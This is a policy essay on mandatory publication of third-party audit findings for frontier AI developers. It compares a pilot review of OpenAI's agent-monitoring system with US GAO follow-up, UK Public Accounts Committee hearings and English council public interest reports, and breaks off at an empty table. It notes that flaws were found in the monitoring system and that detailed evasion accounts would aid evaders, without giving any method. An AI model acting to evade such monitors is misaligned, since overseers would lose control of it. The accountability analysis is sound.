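# Mandatory Publication of Third-Party Audit Findings as an Accountability Mechanism for AI Developers

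## What a duty to publish audit findings is and how it is supposed to work

A publication duty is a legal obligation to make an audit's findings public, including those that embarrass the audited organisation. Such duties are familiar in government, where public auditors report on departments and councils. They are new for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define these companies by the computing power they use in training and sometimes by their revenue. Illinois passed an audit law for them in 2026. The hope is that people who can see a fault will press for it to be fixed. Whether they do depends on who they are, how much they can see and what they can do about it.

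Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each placed a researcher inside OpenAI. They found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

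So the company that had the weakness was also the one that held the full account of it, decided what to do and reported that the work was finished. A publication duty would change who holds the full account, but it would change who decides what to do and who reports that the work is finished only if its drafters considered those questions too.

### Audits, evaluations and verification

People in AI use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, but the difference matters because a duty to publish audit findings covers only what counts as an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. It describes an audit as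 a larger exercise, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats evaluations as the test procedures an audit relies on, so poor evaluations make for a poor audit. Examples of these evaluations are red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

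A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of the organisation it examines (the audited body). An adverse finding is the auditor's conclusion that the audited body failed a requirement or has a serious weakness. Auditors therefore need requirements to audit against, but Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists yet for frontier AI. An auditor can instead use regulation, industry practice or the developer's own safety framework, the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The drawback of using the developer's framework is that a developer with a vague one will fail fewer of its own requirements than a developer with a strict one.

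Outside critics can check whether a developer has published a document, but they need access to the company to check whether the work behind it was sound. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

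An auditor's independence depends mostly on money and careers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit, make the rest of the team disclose theirs, keep auditing separate from consulting, and require cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. The fee should not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these rules are enough, since an auditor who hopes for another contract or continued access still has a reason to be lenient. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but that limit would be hard to apply in an industry with so few clients. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers release alongside new models. Developers had done 68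 per cent of them in-house, and some of the outside evaluators took funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

### The parts of a publication duty

A legislature imposing the duty must settle at least nine questions: who writes the report, who publishes it, how much is published, how soon, who may redact it, who sees the full text, who must respond, who checks the response, and what happens if the audited body does nothing.

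If the auditor writes the report but the audited body publishes it, the audited body can choose the publication date and the framing. Showing the company a draft is less of a problem than it sounds. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies set points at which to correct factual errors and add evidence. They would also record companies' objections, where appropriate in the report itself, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

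The same authors want every report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would let auditors and companies publish a summary or a redacted version, with text removed to protect secrets, security or safety, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. There are good reasons to redact, since a precise account of how to evade a monitoring system would help people evade it. But the audited body, which usually knows best which passages are dangerous, also has the strongest motive to call a passage dangerous when it is merely embarrassing.

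Apollo Research, another AI safety evaluator, got better terms from OpenAI in November 2026 than METR and Redwood had. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work publicly an essential part of the agreement. When an auditor can say that evidence is missing, readers can discount the affected conclusions and are less likely to assume that the summary is complete.

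The timing of publication matters more for AI audits than for audits of a council's accounts, for example. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the assessment, and the public summary appeared three months after that date. Some regimes delay publication deliberately. Under conditional publication, a finding becomes public only if the audited body fails to fix the problem by a deadline.

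A duty to respond requires the audited body to say publicly, by a deadline, what it will do about each finding. Follow-up action means actually making those changes, and someone other than the audited body has to check that they were made. The duty can achieve little if the law penalizes only a failure to publish, because a company can then comply fully by publishing every finding without changing anything.

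### From publication to action

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the standard account from the study of government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone is therefore not enough, because it does not guarantee that any specific forum will scrutinise what is made public.

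Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, and some think that reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens includes consequences but counts informal ones, such as a damaged public image, partly because ombudsmen who cannot formally punish anyone still secure redress. Kun (2025) applies the scheme to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?* and takes the stricter view that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun also adds a separate final step, updating the AI system, reasoning that the purpose of the process is to improve future behaviour.

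Bovens points out that public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament puts pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the head of the agency. A private AI company has no minister above it, which seems to me the central difficulty in borrowing the public model.

 The pressure has to come from somewhere else.

Publishing audit findings could work partly through users' ordinary choices. In *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe an "action cycle" in which users perceive and understand new information, then choose differently, and the organisation notices and changes its practice. Their example in *What Makes Transparency Work?* (2009) is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post a letter grade from their latest inspection in the window since 1998.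 Inspectors elsewhere collected similar information but left it in government files. Early research on the Los Angeles grades found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

A frontier AI audit is a long way from a letter in a window. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Transparency Policies*, list six conditions under which disclosure works best:

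1. A lack of information contributes substantially to the problem, and disclosure can fill the gap.
2. The problem lends itself to measurement.
3. The result is simple enough to communicate.
4. Users have the will and the capacity to choose better.
5. The disclosing organisation can feasibly improve.
6. It is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others.

AI audits do poorly on the second and third because they lack agreed criteria and their findings are technical. The sixth is the most serious obstacle. Fung and colleagues give the example of leaded petrol. Congress could have required labels on the pumps and left the choice to drivers, but legislators judged it unacceptable to leave some communities with more lead than others, so they banned leaded petrol. A severe AI accident is more like lead than a dirty kitchen because it could hurt people who never chose the product.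 By that reasoning, the law should require developers to fix the most serious faults, and publication should support that requirement. Fung and colleagues likewise regard transparency in general as a complement to other public intervention.

Legislators and voters can both act on published findings, but under different conditions. Legislators can hold hearings and change the law if they have staff who understand the finding and the patience to return to it. They can cut a public agency's budget, but the nearest equivalent for a private developer is withholding government contracts. Voters act through the legislators they elect, and they must first hear about the finding and care more about it than about most other issues on the ballot.

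To act on a published finding, customers need a comparable finding about a rival product, and a rival they can switch to. Businesses and government agencies can do this more easily than individuals. Brundage and colleagues expect them to rely on shared audits instead of each assessing the system alone, and want governments to write audit requirements into procurement. Investors have to believe that a reported fault will cost the company money. Insurers need standardised data on risk before they can price it, and some currently exclude AI-related harms altogether, so they have no premium to raise. Large investors, insurers and buyers can also demand an audit report privately as a condition of doing business, so publication is most useful to people without that bargaining power.

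A regulator needs legal power to act on the faults an audit finds. If the law only requires a developer to publish documents, the regulator can act when a document is missing but may be unable to act when a published one describes a weak safeguard. Courts need someone to bring a claim, which usually happens after the harm. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can help a company show that it took reasonable care. By the same logic, a published finding that the developer did not address should count against it, since the finding is evidence that the developer knew of the problem. Staff may learn from a public report what their managers already knew, and can object or resign, but they need protection from retaliation and some prospect that management will listen.

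Publication also has a deterrent effect, even with few readers. Bovens gives the example of school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK, who put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports by complaining or moving their children, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Actors anticipate a bad judgement and adjust beforehand. For this to work on an AI developer, its managers must expect the auditor to find the fault and the published version to include it. But the expectation of exposure also gives a company a reason to hide things from the auditor. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, lists firms that game the system among the standard obstacles to effective disclosure.

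### How to tell whether anything changed

The usual measure of follow-up is the implementation rate, the share of an auditor's recommendations that the audited body has carried out within a set period. Whoever keeps the count judges whether a recommendation has been carried out. Supreme audit institutions, the highest public auditors of their countries, such as the US Government Accountability Office, use these rates to report on their own work, though even a high rate can mean little.

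Suppose an auditor makes ten recommendations, nine about record-keeping and one about a safeguard that does not work. If the audited body carries out only the nine, the implementation rate is 90 per cent, but the safeguard still does not work. An auditor whose own performance is judged by this rate has an incentive to write more recommendations like the nine, because the audited body is likely to accept them. If the audited body itself reports that the nine are complete, and the auditor lacks the time to check, the rate measures only what the body says it has done. And if managers had already planned six of the nine changes before the auditor arrived, the audit brought about only three changes, but the rate is still 90 per cent.

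Stephen Casper and three co-authors used a much stricter count for frontier AI in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 179 that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. They also checked a slightly wider set of 211 adverse findings for any uptake in public policy and found it for 40, with binding action in one case.

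This count errs in the other direction, because it treats a company that quietly repaired a fault, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, as not having responded. Brundage and colleagues cite such repairs, in which developers addressed safety issues that British and American government testers had found before release. So 86 per cent is better read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing. The number is still damaging, because outsiders cannot tell quiet repairs from neglected findings, an uncertainty that a duty to respond would remove.

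Neither measure separates the effect of publication from the effect of the audit itself. An audited body might fix a fault simply because an expert pointed it out in private. To isolate the effect of publication, a researcher would have to compare similar organisations that underwent similar audits, some with published findings and some without, and then inspect the faults themselves. Deterrence makes even that comparison difficult, because a developer that repairs a weakness before the auditor arrives leaves no finding to count.

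## National audit offices in the United States and the United Kingdom

Public auditors settled long ago who controls an audit report. The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) adopted declarations of principles in Lima in 1977 and Mexico City in 2007, both reprinted in its *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013). Under the Mexico declaration, the auditor decides what a report contains and when to publish it, unless a law sets the date. The auditor may publish once it has formally delivered the report to the authority named by law, such as a parliament. It may consider the audited body's views but does not need that body's consent.

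The Lima text also requires an audit office to report its findings every year to parliament or another responsible public body, and this report "shall be published". INTOSAI reasons that publication spreads the findings, prompts discussion of them and improves the chances of enforcing them.

There is an exception for secrets. If a finding involves an interest that the law protects, or that deserves protection, the audit office itself must weigh that interest against the benefits of disclosure. In the METR and Redwood pilot, by contrast, OpenAI, the audited company, could redact the findings.

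The declarations contain little about private companies. The Lima text covers commercial enterprises in which the government has a substantial stake or a dominating influence, and it requires public reports on them to protect industrial and trade secrets. The Mexico text would let auditors follow public money to any recipient, whatever its legal form. A public auditor could therefore audit an AI developer that received a government grant, but mainly on how it used the grant.

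INTOSAI also says that audited bodies must comment on findings within a set period and state what they have done about them, which is effectively a duty to respond. The auditor should have its own system for checking what was done and should send follow-up reports to the legislature, one of its committees or the audited body's governing board. For a company, the board is the obvious recipient, but a follow-up report that the board reads in private creates no public pressure.

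Neither declaration binds governments. In 2011 the UN General Assembly encouraged its members to apply both "in a manner consistent with their national institutional structures", which leaves them considerable discretion. According to the Mexico declaration itself, no audit office met all of its detailed provisions. Years later, many Commonwealth audit offices still fell well short of the standard, according to *Making SAI independence a reality*, a paper circulated by PASAI, the Pacific association of audit offices. The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) cautions that publishing audit reports may bring limited benefit without suitable supporting mechanisms. The American and British systems are useful examples because both have long had such mechanisms.

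### One report's route through the GAO

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) belongs to the legislative branch. Congress created it in 1921, and it now has about 3,500 staff and costs over $900 million a year. Most of its work starts with Congress, so a typical GAO report has at least one powerful reader there from the outset. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2025) counts 538 requests from 90 per cent of the full committees in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

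A 2026 GAO report on the Pentagon's use of AI began in the usual way, with a provision in a Senate report on the annual defence bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about ten uses of AI. It found that the working council on responsible AI, where those parts are meant to resolve common problems, stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. During that gap, four of the ten parts had difficulties that joint discussion could have eased. Only three of the ten posts in the division responsible for the council were filled as of February 2026. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter setting out its duties and meeting schedule, and address the staffing gap.

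Before publishing, GAO sends the agency a draft and invites formal comments, which it normally prints in the final report. Here the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. Agreeing is easy for an agency at this stage because it has not yet had to do anything.

After an audit report is published, section 720 of title 31 of the US Code requires the head of the agency to tell Congress in writing, by a fixed deadline, what the agency has done about the recommendations. This statement goes to the oversight committees. The appropriations committees, which decide how much money the agency gets, receive one with a later budget request.

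GAO also lists each recommendation in a public database and updates its status. GAO staff decide whether the agency has done enough to close a recommendation as implemented. They can also close one as not implemented, for example when changed circumstances have made it irrelevant. An agency cannot close a recommendation by declaring the work finished, whereas OpenAI could declare its own work finished when it told METR and Redwood that it had patched its safeguards.

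When an agency stalls, one of GAO's two main ways to press harder is to ask Congress to step in. It did so in the same report on the Pentagon, asking lawmakers to consider directing the department to act on two earlier recommendations that were still open. One concerned which organisations handle particular kinds of AI collaboration, and the other concerned who should identify the department's AI workforce, and by when.

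GAO can also designate a recommendation as a priority and raise it with the head of the agency in a published letter. The results are mixed. The State Department had 13 priority recommendations in April 2025 and had implemented six of them by September 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). Legis1 reported that NASA had made no progress in a year on four of its priority recommendations, including ones on cybersecurity and the cost of the Artemis Moon programme. A low rate is unsurprising, since a priority list contains only recommendations the agency has not yet implemented, but these cases show that publicity aimed at a named official does not guarantee action.

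### What the GAO's figures measure

Every year, GAO publishes the share of its recommendations that have been implemented. In fiscal 2024, the last year it measured this over four years, the rate was 70 per cent. GAO then switched to a five-year period, and the rate rose to 77 per cent and then 78 per cent. The figures below come from GAO's *Performance* page.

| Fiscal year | Recommendations implemented | Years allowed | Times GAO testified to Congress |
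|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 76% | 4 | 67 |
| 2022 | 77% | 4 | 72 |
| 2023 | 75% | 4 | 57 |
| 2024 | 70% | 4 | 60 |
| 2025 | 77% | 5 | 46 |
| 2026 | 78% | 5 | 47 |

The seven-point rise after 2024 may reflect only the extra year agencies had to finish the same recommendations. The 2024 figure covers recommendations made four years earlier and the 2025 figure covers those made five years earlier, so both go back to 2020. If GAO counted in whole fiscal years both times, the two figures describe the same batch, and the rise does not show that agencies became more responsive.

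The rate has stayed in the seventies with either period. GAO recorded between 73 and 79 per cent from 2015 to 2020, so no year from 2015 to 2026 reached the current target of 80 per cent. Public bodies carrying out about three-quarters of what auditors recommend looks much better than the record Casper and his co-authors found for frontier AI companies. But GAO has the access to find out whether an agency acted, while Casper's team could count only public responses. Five years is also a long time for an AI developer, which may have replaced the audited model several times by then.

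One open recommendation would have Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, equalise its payments for certain services across health care settings. This could save $157 billion over ten years, according to an estimate cited by FedManager's *GAO*. GAO estimates that all the open recommendations to agencies and Congress together could bring measurable benefits of $132 billion to $251 billion.

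GAO always has open recommendations because it makes so many. It issued 1,833 in fiscal 2025 and 1,173 in fiscal 2026. NASA alone had 46 open when Legis1 wrote about it. Congress is also slow to act. FedManager reports that nearly a quarter of the more than 1,150 recommendations GAO has addressed to Congress since 2000 remained unresolved in April 2026.

### The British hearing

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) audits central government, while separate local auditors examine English councils. The NAO's head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons, not of the government. The NAO sends its draft report to the department concerned so that the two can agree on the facts before publication. This takes time, but makes it harder for the department to dispute those facts at the later hearing.

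The distinctive part of the UK system is the hearing. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs whose chair by convention comes from the opposition, takes up many NAO reports and questions the department's accounting officer in public. The accounting officer, usually the department's most senior civil servant, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan is poor value can ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead. The auditor and the committee then learn of the direction, which leaves a record of who wanted the project if it later goes wrong.

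After the hearing, the committee publishes its own report and recommendations. The government normally replies within two months in a document called a Treasury Minute. For each recommendation, it states whether it agrees and when it expects to finish carrying it out. Later progress reports list which recommendations departments have completed.

A government can accept a recommendation without completing it, and has good reason to prefer acceptance as the measure. Agreeing with a committee of MPs ends an awkward exchange, whereas finishing the work may take years and money. The Treasury's progress reports also rely largely on the government's own account of what it has completed. GAO's method is stricter on this point because GAO itself decides when to close a recommendation. The NAO and the committee can check progress by returning to a subject in a new report, but they cannot do so for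 every recommendation.

The British system also requires a named person to explain an adverse finding aloud to a committee whose members have read it and can ask follow-up questions. The committee is a forum in Bovens's sense, and a developer that only posts an audit summary on its website does not have to answer to one.

The committee also does not depend on a threat to cut the department's budget. The Commons formally approves government spending, but a government with a majority nearly always gets what it asks for. The Treasury controls what departments can spend, coordinates the replies to the committee, and has its own interest in value for money. A department that ignores the committee risks both public embarrassment and less sympathetic treatment from the Treasury, and it is hard to know which worries its officials more.

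### Findings that waited for years

An old recommendation about Medicaid shows how long a published recommendation can go without being acted on. Medicaid is the health programme for people on low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund jointly. States can get permission to depart from its normal rules to test a different approach. These experiments, called section 1115 demonstrations, are supposed to be "budget neutral", meaning they should cost the federal government no more than the ordinary programme would have.

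In January 2008 GAO recommended that Congress consider requiring the health department to improve its review of these projects, with more attention to fiscal responsibility. Congress acted more than 17 years later, on 4 July 2025. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) explains that the new law directs the chief actuary of the federal agency that runs Medicaid to certify that a project is budget neutral before it can be approved. According to GAO, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, expected this to save about $3 billion over ten years.

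GAO had published the recommendation from the start and still listed it as open in May 2025, so secrecy cannot explain the delay. Congress made the change in a huge tax and spending law whose sponsors needed savings. The law also limited how states can use taxes on health care providers to finance their share of Medicaid, a measure estimated to save $191 billion. Congress probably adopted GAO's old recommendation because it was looking for savings, and the recommendation was probably available because GAO had written it down, kept it on a list and continued to ask for it.

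This was one of 11 recommendations that Congress fully addressed in the year to May 2026. Well over 200 remain open, and at that pace Congress would need more than two decades to address them, even if GAO made no new ones.

The Pentagon still has not fixed problems with its inventory of spare parts for the F-35 fighter. GAO audits have found weaknesses in it since 2019, according to *ABD'de F-35 uçaklarına ait yaklaşık 17 bin yedek parçanın Pentagon sisteminde kayıtlı*, an account of the latest report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. In 2023 GAO reported that a main contractor had lost track of more than a million parts, worth over $85 million, between 2018 and 2022. The Pentagon still does not know what happened to them. The latest audit found about 17,000 parts, worth perhaps $2.5 billion, that were missing from the Pentagon's system. About 6 per cent of the records in a December 2025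 dataset gave a part's value as one cent or less. Overall, GAO judged that the department had made very little progress.

These findings drew public attention, including news coverage in Turkey. The Pentagon also acts on some of what GAO tells it about this aircraft. GAO (2026) counts $5.1 billion in financial benefits from work to make the F-35 more reliable and easier to maintain. One plausible explanation is that the air force wants a more reliable aircraft anyway, while an accurate parts ledger mostly helps auditors and taxpayers.

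The Pentagon's financial accounts have a similar history, although the auditors are an independent firm and the department's inspector general. The department as a whole has failed all nine of its annual audits, which began in 2018, and the results are public. Arab News' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances* describes 149 outdated financial management systems, some running on 50-year-old code. Congress has set a deadline for passing that falls in the fiscal year starting in October 2027.

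In 2026, 14 of the department's 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11 the year before, and the units that passed held a majority of its assets for the first time. Arab News links the effort to pass audits to the administration's request for a record $1.5 trillion in defence spending, since the Pentagon wants to show lawmakers that they can trust it with the money. The administration made the request despite the department's nine failed audits. A legislature that controls a department's budget may still be unwilling to cut it as a penalty, especially if it considers the department essential.

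### How much is due to publication

GAO's figures cannot separate the effect of publishing a report from the effect of sending it to Congress, because GAO does both with most of its reports. Comparing these with its classified reports, which Congress and the agency see but the public does not, would better isolate the effect of publication. But the classified reports cover different subjects and agencies, so a difference in how often agencies implement the recommendations would be hard to interpret.

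The largest changes appear to come through the legislature. In fiscal 2026 Congress took back loan funds that the Department of Energy was not expected to use, which GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) counts as a saving of $10.1 billion. That is about a sixth of the financial benefits GAO claimed for the year, and it did not require the department's agreement. GAO also reports that Congress approved more than 60 directives to agencies in the annual defence law, and more than 30 provisions in spending bills, that drew on its work or matched it. Counting measures that only matched its work is generous, since some might have passed anyway, and GAO has an interest in the count. Still, these measures give agencies orders or set conditions on money, which a newspaper story cannot do.

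GAO also makes recommendations to Congress, which has nobody above it with power over its budget. Congress has addressed a little over three-quarters of those made since 2000. Federal agencies reach about the same share within five years. The comparison is rough, and somewhat unfair to Congress because passing a law is harder than rewriting a procedure. Still, it fits the idea that bodies act faster when someone above them expects a response.

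The record of hearings offers only weak evidence that they prompt agencies to implement recommendations. GAO officials testified 72 times in 2022 and 60 times in 2024, and the four-year implementation rate fell from 77 to 70 per cent between those years. However, each annual rate reflects several years of earlier pressure, and committee staff can press an agency without holding a hearing. Testimonies fell further, to 47 in 2026 against a target of 90, but the later implementation rates use a five-year measure and cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

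Publicity and budget pressure seem to explain little about why agencies act on small recommendations. Few voters will hear about the charter of the Pentagon's working council, and no committee is likely to cut defence spending over it. The department agreed with the recommendation, and if it acts, it will probably be because the request was sensible and GAO will keep checking until it does. A private follow-up system could achieve some of this. Publication helps mainly by making it harder for either side to drop the matter quietly.

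So publication was probably the smaller cause of the expensive changes, and perhaps of the minor ones too. A published finding remains available until someone with power wants to use it, which took 17 years in the Medicaid case. Some countries have decided not to rely on that, and South Africa has given its Auditor-General binding powers. Budget pressure would be even weaker against a private AI developer, because one that earns most of its revenue from other customers could afford to lose its government contracts.

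## Public interest reports on English councils

English councils have a specific duty to publish adverse findings. An auditor who finds a serious problem can issue a public interest report, which the council must publish and discuss at an open meeting. The auditor is usually a private accounting firm, and the best-known reports concern council-owned companies, so the system is slightly closer to a commercial audit than the GAO's or the NAO's work is.

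### What the 2014 Act requires

Section 24 and Schedule 7 of the Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 require an auditor to consider whether the public interest calls for a report on any matter that comes to its notice during the audit. The matter can concern the council or an entity connected with it, such as a company it owns. The auditor can report before the audit is finished, which became important once audits began to run years late. The Act leaves the decision to report to the auditor's judgement, but local electors can add some pressure by objecting to the accounts under section 27 over any matter that could justify a public interest report.

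The auditor sends the report to the council and to the Secretary of State, the minister responsible for local government. The council then has to take four steps:

1. As soon as practicable, it publishes the report on its website and gives every councillor a copy.
2. Within a month of the auditor sending the report, it holds a meeting to consider it. It announces the meeting at least eight days ahead and attaches the report to the agenda.
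3. At the meeting, councillors decide whether the report requires any action and, if so, what the council will do.
4. The council tells the auditor what it decided and publishes a summary of the decisions, which the auditor must first approve.

The Act makes this hard to evade. The full council has to consider the report, so its leaders cannot deal with it themselves or hand it to a committee. They also cannot withhold it as commercially confidential. Councils can normally keep "exempt information", which includes sensitive business matters, out of their public papers, but the Act removes that protection from public interest reports. The auditor may send copies to anyone, so a council gains little by delaying publication. But councillors can still exclude the public while they discuss other confidential matters, and can leave what they decide then out of the published summary.

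The larger gap comes after the meeting. Councillors may decide to do nothing. If they promise changes, Schedule 7 does not require anyone to check that the council made them, and sets no penalty if it did not. The Act requires the council to respond publicly within weeks, but follow-up action depends on the council's willingness, the auditor returning to the subject, or ministers intervening.

Auditors can also make a written recommendation, usually called a statutory recommendation. Like a public interest report, it goes to the Secretary of State, and the council must decide whether to accept it at the same kind of meeting and by the same one-month deadline. The council does not have to publish it immediately, but the text goes out with the agenda. The National Audit Office (2019) gives failure to manage a major project as a typical subject for a public interest report, and telling a council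 to produce more detailed and realistic savings plans as an example of a statutory recommendation.

### Nottingham and Robin Hood Energy

Nottingham City Council set up an energy supplier, Robin Hood Energy, in 2015 to tackle fuel poverty. It hoped to win customers from established companies such as British Gas. In 2019 the energy regulator, Ofgem, gave the company a month to pay £9.5 million, and the company had to rely on public money to keep operating.

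The council's auditor, the accounting firm Grant Thornton, was well behind schedule when it presented its findings on the 2018/19 accounts to the council's audit committee on 31 July 2020, 16 months after the financial year had ended. Ten days later it issued a public interest report, according to its *Annual Audit Letter* (2020). In the report, the firm concluded that the council had not appreciated how large and risky a business it was entering. By then the council had lost £24 million on the company, as Ford reported in *Nottingham agrees governance overhaul*.

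The full council met on 27 August, 17 days after the auditor issued the report, and streamed the meeting online because of Covid restrictions. *City Council sets out way forward from auditor's report*, on the council's own news site, My Nottingham News, describes an action plan covering the auditor's 13 recommendations. One speaker said they felt "at least partially vindicated" and urged the council's leaders to show courage, according to West Bridgford Wire's *City Council deputy leader*. The leader, David Mellen, promised to act on the recommendations, and the council agreed measures to improve its oversight of the companies it owned.

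In September the council announced that it would sell the company's customers to British Gas and close the business. The sale did not cover the losses, which later estimates put at about £38 million. Ministers commissioned an outside review of the council late in 2020, and an improvement board began overseeing the council early the next year. These steps did not prevent a wider financial collapse. In November 2023 the finance director declared that the council could not balance its budget, and the government sent in commissioners the following February.

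The year before the report, Ofgem had already made it plain that Robin Hood Energy was in trouble. The report may have hastened the company's sale, which came only weeks later, but a company that needed repeated public support would probably have closed anyway. The report more clearly led to changes in how Nottingham oversaw its companies, because the council adopted them in direct response to the recommendations, though by then it had been running an energy supplier for five years.

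### Croydon

Grant Thornton's report on Croydon, a borough in south London, appeared ten weeks after the one on Nottingham. Croydon's difficulties also involved a company it owned, the developer Brick by Brick. The council lent the company more than £70 million to redevelop the Fairfield Halls arts centre, a project completed in 2019. In *The audit report Tony Newman always has been a coward*, an article on the local news site Inside Croydon, Lee (2020) relays the view that the unexplained departure of the council's finance director in December 2018 was central to its troubles.

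The auditor accused Croydon council of "corporate blindness", according to The MJ, a weekly magazine for local government. The report was 21 pages long. The Croydon Conservatives, a partisan source, highlighted one failure that readers could understand without knowing accounting: a company wholly owned by the council did not file an annual report, and the registrar struck it off.

Lee counts half a dozen senior figures, including the chief executive and the council leader, who lost their positions in the weeks before the report was published. The new leader, Hamida Ali, took over on 22 October 2020. The council published the report the next day, and Ali apologised. Croydon Council announced at the same time, in *New council leader apologises and pledges swift and decisive action*, that it accepted all 20 recommendations. It had not yet held the meeting at which the Act required councillors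 to decide on a response.

On 11 November the council's finance director issued a section 114 notice, which stops all but essential spending when a council cannot balance its budget. The budget gap that year was about £66 million. The government reviewed the council, appointed a panel to oversee its improvement and let it borrow up to £120 million for running costs. Councils may normally borrow only to invest.

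Expectation of the report, rather than public anger at it, may explain the departures that came before publication. Auditors generally consult the people they criticise, so senior figures probably knew what was coming. That would be the anticipatory effect Bovens describes among head teachers, although here it came too late to prevent the damage. The shortage of money would have forced drastic action anyway. The report's most likely contribution was to give a new leader an agreed list of what had gone wrong and less room to play it down.

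### Why auditors issue so few reports

The National Audit Office's *Local auditor reporting in England 2018* described a persistently high level of qualified audit reports, in which the auditor judges that something is seriously wrong, at local public bodies. For 2017-18, auditors had given 208 local bodies, or 22 per cent, a qualified conclusion on whether they had proper arrangements for securing value for money. Most were in the NHS, but 40 were in local government, where 20 conclusions were still to come. Yet the NAO had found only three public interest reports, according to Local Government Lawyer.

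The Croydon Conservatives counted four across the country between 2014 and the Croydon report. The two totals would be consistent if the Nottingham report was the fourth. That suggests roughly three reports in the first few years of the Act and two in 2020. Auditors have issued others since, including a second on Croydon, but a reliable count for each year is hard to assemble. The National Audit Office (2024) said in reply to an information request that its online record of local audit reports was only as complete as the documents audit firms sent in.

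Legal risk partly explains the low numbers. Before issuing the second Croydon report, on Fairfield Halls, Grant Thornton consulted the people and organisations affected and reviewed their responses with its lawyers. In late 2021 the council expected the report that December, but it appeared in January 2022, more than two years after the project was completed. Officials and companies named in a report deserve a chance to correct mistakes in it, but an auditor that expects a legal dispute also has a reason not to write one.

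The 2014 Act lets an auditor charge the council for the reasonable cost of a report, and even for the cost of deciding not to issue one. This protects the auditor from having to work unpaid, but it also means billing a council for criticism it did not want. The council may dispute what was reasonable, and is often already short of money.

Auditors can raise a problem with less publicity than a public interest report brings. Since the 2020-21 accounts, an auditor who finds a significant weakness in how a council secures value for money has had to report it and make a recommendation, according to the National Audit Office's guide to local audit reports. Clifton's *Lessons from recent auditors' annual reports* reviews just under 100 of these reports for 2022-23, covering about 30 per cent of English councils, in which auditors identified more than 700 areas for improvement. An auditor who has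 already put a weakness in writing, and whose council agrees with it, may reasonably see little to gain from a public interest report. But few members of the public read an auditor's annual report, whereas a public interest report puts the problem before the full council at a meeting that anyone can watch.

Amyas Morse, who then headed the NAO, blamed the audited bodies. He expected that anyone who asked where the auditors had been would be told "they did the job, but you weren't listening". He was partly right, since local bodies kept receiving qualified reports after years of warnings. But auditors seldom used their legal power to make councils discuss those warnings in public, which also made the power a weak deterrent.

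### Late audits

Auditors can only report problems they have noticed, and from the late 2010s they fell far behind on their audits. The National Audit Office's *Progress update timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England* gives the share of local bodies whose auditors gave an opinion on time up to 2021-22. The figure for 2022-23 comes from the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* and measures something slightly different, the share of bodies that published audited accounts by the original deadline.

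| Financial year | On time |
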